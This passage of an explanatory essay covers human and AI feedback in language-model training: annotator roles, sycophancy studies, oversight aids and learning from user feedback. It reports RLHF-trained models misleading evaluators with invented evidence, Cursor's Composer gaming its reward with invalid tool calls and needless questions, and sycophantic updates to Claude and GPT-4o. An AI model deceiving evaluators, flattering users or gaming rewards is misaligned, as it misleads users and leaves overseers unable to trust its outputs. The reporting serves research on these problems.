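| R1-Zero | Demonstrations and comparisons in post-training | Most of the problems, answers and tests, and the reward rules |
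| R1 | Most new demonstrations, and comparisons about helpfulness | Rewritten reasoning, checks on outputs, requests, safety guidelines |
| Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data | Requests, answers and comparisons | Instructions, a sample conversation and the choice of models |
| Absolute Zero | Problems and answers as well | Python, the types of task, the rules for valid tasks, the reward formula |

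All of them also start from a model that has learned from text people wrote. The judge may carry over earlier human labels too. In Constitutional AI, the model that wrote the critiques and revisions had learned to be helpful from human comparisons. Its judgments cost little partly because Anthropic had already paid for those comparisons and could reuse what the model had learned from them.

Moving from labels to principles also makes more depend on each human decision. With 16 principles and 182,831 comparisons, each principle guided about 11,400 comparisons on average. The feedback model will therefore apply a mistaken principle thousands of times, whereas an annotator's mistake about one pair of answers will probably have little effect.

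With AI feedback, the lawyer might write two pages of principles instead of comparing 10,000 pairs of reviews. This would take days rather than months, but she would have to state in advance things she normally recognises only when she sees them. If her principles rewarded quoting the liability cap and never mentioned definitions, the AI judge could choose review A every time, and somebody would still have to read some of the reviews to find out.

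## What human ratings are worth when models outperform the raters

If the lawyer reads some of the reviews that an AI judge has chosen, she might be applying the developer's standards, giving her own professional opinion, or helping to decide how the model should behave. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely say which role they want annotators to play, even though it affects whom they should hire and what they should do when annotators disagree.

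### What a rating is supposed to be

On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to her. On the evidence model, her judgment gives them a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. On the authority model, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are. A random, representative group acts as a "mini-legislature", and its decisions bind the developer to some degree even if the developer disagrees.

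Suppose ten lawyers compare the two reviews of the supply agreement, and seven prefer B.

| Model | What the split means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some lawyers misjudged what the designers want | Use one label, and drop lawyers who often diverge from the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Some lawyers are mistaken | Choose lawyers for expertise, and usually go with the majority |
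| Evidence about preferences | Opinion among lawyers is divided | Record the 70%, and keep the dissenters |
| Authority | The group has voted | Settle it by a fair rule, often majority vote, and keep the dissenters |

The choice between graded and majority labels affects training. With graded labels like those in Constitutional AI, a label of 70% in favour of one response gives the reward model a target score difference of 0.85 between the two responses, whereas a majority label sets no limit on that difference.

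Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The roughly 73% agreement among those annotators therefore partly reflects how OpenAI selected them. Anthropic's early RLHF work was closer to evidence, because it mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

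Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If the lawyer is told only to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, she doesn't know whether to use company policy, her own view or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree. He also warns that a developer could claim to defer to experts or the public while selecting annotators who share its views, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it still holds. He recommends a separate process for each kind of question. For instance, designers could decide the model's tone, while a representative group decides whether it should take sides in political controversies.

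When a model outperforms its raters, human ratings lose more value in some of these roles than in others. If the model answers questions about drug doses more accurately than the annotators, their opinions are weaker evidence about doses. But a model can only predict what a community prefers, and greater accuracy doesn't give it the authority to decide on the community's behalf.

### How often annotators agree

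Raw agreement can mislead, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Experts with a detailed rubric can do better. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level economists or social scientists graded the results of 280 AI-assisted research runs and reached an average kappa of 0.67, though they still disagreed on a fair number of cases.

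Some disagreement would remain even if everyone rated perfectly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Several preferences depended on context, such as whether a model should do something by default or only on request. A choice between two answers records none of this. Sorting the responses into categories also required judgment, and agreement between the two people who did it was only moderate (kappa = 0.49).

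### What annotators reward besides quality

Annotators can also agree for bad reasons. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. A sycophantic answer agrees with or flatters the user when it shouldn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to measure how much annotators reward agreement. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted the annotators' choices with

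$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's influence. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in data kept out of the fitting, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points, so it could take an even contest to 56%. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

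The assistants of that period were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy but reduced others, so human preferences can't fully explain the behaviour.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also considers whether the user deserved agreement. It used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human comparisons. On a test of 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of human judges 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

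| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public comparison site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, since its voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, perhaps partly because they choose whichever answer they personally like. A developer could reduce the problem by changing who rates the answers and what the raters are asked, or by rebalancing the data before training.

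Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, which the researchers chose because those values seemed likely to reward flattery. That model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained with rubrics that played those values down. Users may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

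### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test, of which there were 34 on average.

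In one study, researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model for question answering against two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a similar-sized model for passing the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

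Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
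|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless.

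Hiring more evaluators would not necessarily help, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single evaluator only when each evaluator is right more than half the time. With the task-specific reward, evaluators recognised wrong answers as wrong 59% of the time before RLHF and 35% afterwards. If they erred independently and at the same rate on every answer, a majority vote of 15 evaluators would have recognised wrong answers 76% of the time before RLHF and 11% afterwards.

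The experiment gave evaluators three minutes, in which most people could read only a fraction of a 5,000-token passage. With an hour, they might have caught many of the errors. The programming reward also gave the model little incentive to handle harder cases. Both models were small and often wrong, so the results show that raters with too little time to check can fail well before a model knows more than they do, but not what happens after that point. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

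### Helping people to rate

One response is to have a model look for flaws and a person check what it finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

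CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewing the answer with its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. A second annotator without a critique gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved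 ratings, so they could only assume that better ratings would produce a better model.

More recent experiments at Google DeepMind varied the kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of about five or six people raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five people would have been right about 90% of the time, so people must often have made mistakes on the same sentences.

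If the AI rater and a person erred independently at these rates, the AI would be right in about 70% of their disagreements. Letting people overrule it everywhere would therefore lower accuracy. Jain and colleagues instead gave people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. If people rate a share $s$ of the sentences, with accuracy $h$ where the AI's accuracy is $a$, the overall gain is

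$$s\,(h - a)$$

On the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain, 14.6% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

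They then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. In a larger follow-up, showing only the evidence raised the human majority's accuracy on uncertain sentences to 84.5%, and the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

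In a later round, the same pool of raters was more practised, and individuals reached 82.7% without help. Showing them evidence no longer improved their ratings, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. The best way to assist a rater therefore depends on how good the rater already is.

Jain and colleagues measured all these scores against labels from more careful human raters. The AI outperformed ordinary raters, but these labels couldn't show that it outperformed the careful ones, because every disagreement with them counted as an error by the AI.

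Assistance can also make people agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial using a paper that four reviewers had originally scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who received the same AI-written critique scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have helped them see the paper's true quality, or it may have anchored them to one opinion.

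*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes another approach, in which experts who can't identify the right answer rule out a wrong one instead. Suppose each question has four options, and experts rule out one of the three wrong options at random. A model with accuracy $A$ will choose the excluded option at a rate of $(1-A)/3$. If it does so 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, even though nobody has supplied a correct answer. This measures the model's average accuracy but doesn't show which of its answers that weren't ruled out are right.

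Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that may be better than people at the task. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using these methods in production.

### The human-quality ceiling

If people can't reliably judge or improve on a model's work, developers have to find better training data elsewhere. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human expertise or human-made products. Examples near this ceiling include an expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment and a task to rebuild complex software that people wrote. Developers can bring their data closer to the ceiling by filtering web pages and hiring experts. To go beyond it, models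 have to produce something better than any available example, which takes more thought and computation.

Forethought considers what this would mean for a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. It expects the ceiling to slow progress once. Let $T_n$ be the time that step $n$ would have taken if human data had stayed useful, and $h$ the factor by which losing it lengthens each step. Then

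$$T'_n = h\,T_n, \qquad \frac{T'_{n+1}}{T'_n} = \frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}$$

If three steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8. Progress is slower, but each step is still shorter than the one before.

The argument depends on $h$ staying constant. If $h$ grew by half with every step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, each of the three steps would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought's reason for a constant handicap is that human data is equally absent at every later stage. It also acknowledges that the ceiling is a vague concept. Data in many fields has already come close to it, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though it thinks they could significantly delay its start.

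It also describes a "paradigm tax". Models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. When a model invents a new technique, no such material exists, and a few papers would not be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn. The model could write the material itself, but that would take time and computation.

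### Is checking easier than solving?

Forethought expects models to get past the ceiling because setting hard problems and verifying the answers is easier than solving them. Checking has to be accurate as well as easy. Suppose a model solves a share $p$ of its problems, and a checker accepts a share $t$ of the correct solutions and $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

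$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are correct ($p$) and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones ($t$). If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong solutions, 91% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it accepts 47.9% of wrong solutions, as Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators did after the model was trained with RLHF, only 17% are correct. Harder problems require a stricter checker because fewer of the model's solutions are correct. At $p$ = 1%, more than half of the accepted solutions are wrong even if the checker accepts only 1% of wrong ones.

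The premise holds best for formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof and $f$ is close to zero, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The premise holds less well for programming, because a program can pass the available tests and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, yet they often accepted the trained model's wrong programs.

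Checking a contract review may take nearly as much skill as writing one. To confirm that a review hasn't missed an exclusion, the lawyer has to read the contract carefully herself. As with Patel's example of a court case, she also can't test the new wording by trial and error. Another route Forethought suggests is for the model to think for longer about the contract and then learn from its improved review, but somebody would still have to establish that the longer thinking had improved it.

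AI research falls between these cases. Developers can run experiments to see whether a new training method works, so they have better feedback than the lawyer. Forethought relies on this feedback when it argues that models could correct their own weaknesses in research. But an experiment doesn't show whether the question was worth asking, and Forethought accepts that there is much less data on research taste than on programming.

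Some experts already have trouble setting problems that models can't solve. According to Dagens PS, a Swedish news site that draws partly on Fast Company's reporting, Mercor pays experts to write cases and problems that a model fails on, and then to correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, does similar work for Surge AI. He has written problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then given them to the latest ChatGPT and got an answer within half an hour.

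This is one mathematician's experience, in a field where models are particularly strong. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is still three or four times what the company can supply, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. Grechuk can at least check whether a proof works. If the lawyer writes the hardest question she can and disagrees with the model's answer, she may have found a failure worth paying for, or she may have made the mistake herself.

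## How the use of a deployed model feeds back into training

An expert who writes problems to defeat a model has to guess where it will fail, whereas a lawyer who uses the model to review her clients' contracts finds some of its failures in the course of her work. If she clicks thumbs-down on a review that missed a renewal date, she gives the developer information that its annotators may not have had. That information affects the model's weights only if the developer uses it in training.

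### From a click to the weights

| Step | What the developer does with the thumbs-down | Why a conversation may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Stores the request, the review and the click | The product keeps no record |
| Consent | Checks the lawyer's settings and her firm's contract | Either one rules out training |
| Filtering | Removes personal details and unusable chats | The chat is spam, or gives no sign of what the user thought |
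| Labelling | Has a model or an annotator work out what went wrong | The complaint is vague, mistaken or a matter of taste |
| Reward signal | Turns the label into a score, a preference pair or a better answer | The new answer is no better than the old one |
| Training run | Adjusts the weights, using other data as well | The developer prefers other data |
| New release | Tests the new version and puts it into the product | The new version fails its tests |

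Developers rarely publish how many conversations they lose at each step. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues say in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) that developers typically discard what users reveal in conversation. Public chat collections suggest that much of the loss happens during filtering, because most messages contain no reaction to an earlier answer.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 67% were new requests, 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback or clarification, 5% repeated one without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

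Some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on that complaint might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers used a language model to examine complaints from another public collection, and it classified 47.9% as containing something that should apply to every user with the same question. If the same share held in WildChat, 1,000 user messages would yield about 127 usable complaints. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined feedback differently.

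The remaining messages also come from an unusual group of conversations. After the fifth turn, 83% of WildChat messages were repeated requests with feedback, but the average conversation had only about 2.5 turns. The logs therefore contain much more information about people who kept repeating their requests than about people who left, whether because the answer was good or because they gave up.

### Chats stored for a later model

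Most developers take a slow route, storing conversations and using some of them to train a later model. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says that most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid annotators, and give users a new model only every few months. Jain works for Cursor, an AI code editor company with a commercial reason to stress the contrast with its own method. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on data from the use of its other products, fits Jain's description.

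The data a developer may store for training depends on its terms and on users' choices. OpenAI lets users opt out, and Anthropic says it relies on users' permission.

The default setting can matter more than whether users have a choice. Suppose only 5% of users change it. A developer that may use chats unless the user objects can train on chats from 95% of users, while one that needs the user's agreement first can train on chats from only 5%. A business contract can override either default. If the lawyer's firm has an agreement that rules out training on its data, her thumbs-down will not be used for training, whatever her own settings.

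Developers have a strong incentive to prefer the first default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes them as eager for new sources of high-quality data as they compete to improve their models. For that reason, the paper examines the privacy policies of six American developers, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

Paid workers read some of the stored chats. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, whom Mercor hired to grade conversations between a chatbot and people who appeared to be real users. Many of them seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Managers normally refer to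 the customer only as "the client", so workers may not know which company's users they are reading.

Katya's grades measure something different from users' reactions. She can see that the chatbot ignored a request to correct only serious mistakes, but not whether the learner's English improved. Her working conditions may also have affected the grades. Managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and workers raced to complete as many as they could before the tasks ran out. This gave them a reason to rush their judgements about tone.

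### New weights every few hours

Cursor feeds programmers' reactions to its Tab model back into training within hours, without annotators. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short period provides a lot of data.

In Jain's simplified example, Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

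$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so training makes Tab more likely to show suggestions like it, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so training makes Tab more likely to show nothing. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

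A simpler approach would be to filter the model's suggestions without changing the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis that found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model's weights to use what the model had already learned about code.

The method needs users' reactions to suggestions from the current weights, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

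Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new model would show 790, and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or 303. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes, while the number of rejected ones falls from 700 to 487. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the result is weak evidence that Tab became better at writing code.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such agents in simulated environments. A programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, so Cursor uses real programmers' reactions instead. It collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version, which it releases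 if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. They could add up over many cycles, but Cursor doesn't show how long they continue.

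Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward. One involved the calls it makes to software tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. If Composer had a 30% chance of completing a task, and the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, a genuine attempt would average −0.4, so training would make such attempts less likely. Training would not discourage invalid calls, because those examples were discarded. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

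The other loophole was to ask the user to clarify the request. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Such questions are often sensible, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

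Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish a job will object. This argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. Most Composer users currently respond to an edit within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

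RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for a coding assistant, in which a new version goes into the product only if users accept more of its suggestions in an A/B test.

### The GPT-4o update

Users are less likely to object when a chatbot agrees with them than when a coding agent writes no code. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

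OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

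Changing the relative weight of two signals can be enough to reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the lawyer's client tells the model he is sure that the supply agreement covers data breaches. One answer corrects him and scores 1.0 on the main signal but 0.2 on the thumbs signal. Another agrees with him and scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, the two answers earn

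$$R_{\text{correct}} = 1.0\,(1-w) + 0.2\,w, \qquad R_{\text{agree}} = 0.4\,(1-w) + 0.9\,w$$

At $w$ = 0.2, the correction scores higher, 0.84 to 0.50. At $w$ = 0.5, agreement scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, although the individual scores have not changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs signal was therefore probably one of several causes, though annotators' known bias toward agreement makes it a plausible one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

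The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to get better clicks. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. The expert testers' opinions were useful because they didn't come from user feedback.

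OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

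### Public votes as training material

Companies can also get feedback from people who have never used their products. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, and developers can use the conversations for training.

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. Arena also tells visitors that it may share their conversations in public research datasets and in private evaluations with developers. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered developers early access to data that included their own models' answers. LMArena said it removed users' personal information before sharing data.

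In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

Several Arena practices contributed to the gap. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while those from Reka, a smaller developer, appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena also let some companies test many versions privately, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three private versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that hosts its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, while one that relies on another company to host its model may get only 20% of the data on request.

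To estimate how much this access helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion weights on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether any gains extended beyond ArenaHard.

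| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style prompts, but scores on MMLU fell slightly. Part of the gain may come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena users also differ from other users. One collection of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so a lawyer couldn't test a model there on a long contract.

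The experiment measures the value of Arena data for supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't isolate the value of the votes, which a developer would normally use for training a reward model or for DPO. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had found that one of its models rarely appeared on Arena. But this conflict of interest doesn't explain why the results on ArenaHard and MMLU differed.

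*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena* summarises the organisers' reply. They say that access to the data is good because it helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, and that other companies could have collected data in the same way. The essay also distinguishes training on a test's actual questions, which is clearly wrong, from training on the same kind of task, which can be legitimate. But Arena users often favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims, so a developer that wants a model to please them may get one that endorses their mistakes.

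### What users write next

A message such as "You missed the renewal date in clause 9" shows the developer what was wrong with an answer, which a vote or a thumbs-down doesn't. Researchers have recently found several ways to train on such messages.

Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, had a Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrite its answers based on what users said next. They treated each rewrite as preferred to the original and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They also summarised each user's earlier chats in a short description, or persona, and included it in training. Where a request had no useful follow-up, the model generated 64 answers instead, and a reward model given the persona selected the best and worst.

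They compared these methods with versions that did not use the user's feedback or persona. In the user-based test, OpenAI's o3 used a user's earlier chats to judge whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval measures performance on general requests.

| Training | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without user feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
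| Rewrites with user feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on what users had said, since rewrites made without their feedback supplied 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on the user-based test. On AlpacaEval, adding feedback or personas changed the score by less than a point. The user signal therefore helped most clearly in fitting answers to individual people. A small human study supports the overall improvement: ten participants compared answers in 50 cases each and preferred the feedback-trained model to the original 72.6% of the time.

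When Jin and colleagues filtered the rewrites with reward models instead of keeping them all, the gains rose from 2.5 to 23.4 points on their user-based tests and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the standard tests. Variety among users also helped, as conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from 10 people.

The experiment tested learning from a company's own users only indirectly. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, so the users' follow-ups referred to answers that Llama hadn't written. They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the training for those tests used simulated users. These simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong, based on labels that OpenAI's annotators had written for PRM800K.

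Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message more directly, without rewrites, a reward model or preference pairs. A model can often correct an answer once it has seen the user's complaint. They therefore show the model the original request along with the later message, and ask how probable each token of its original answer would now be. If a token's probability was $p_{\text{before}}$ and the complaint changes it to $p_{\text{after}}$, the training signal for that token is

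$$A = \ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

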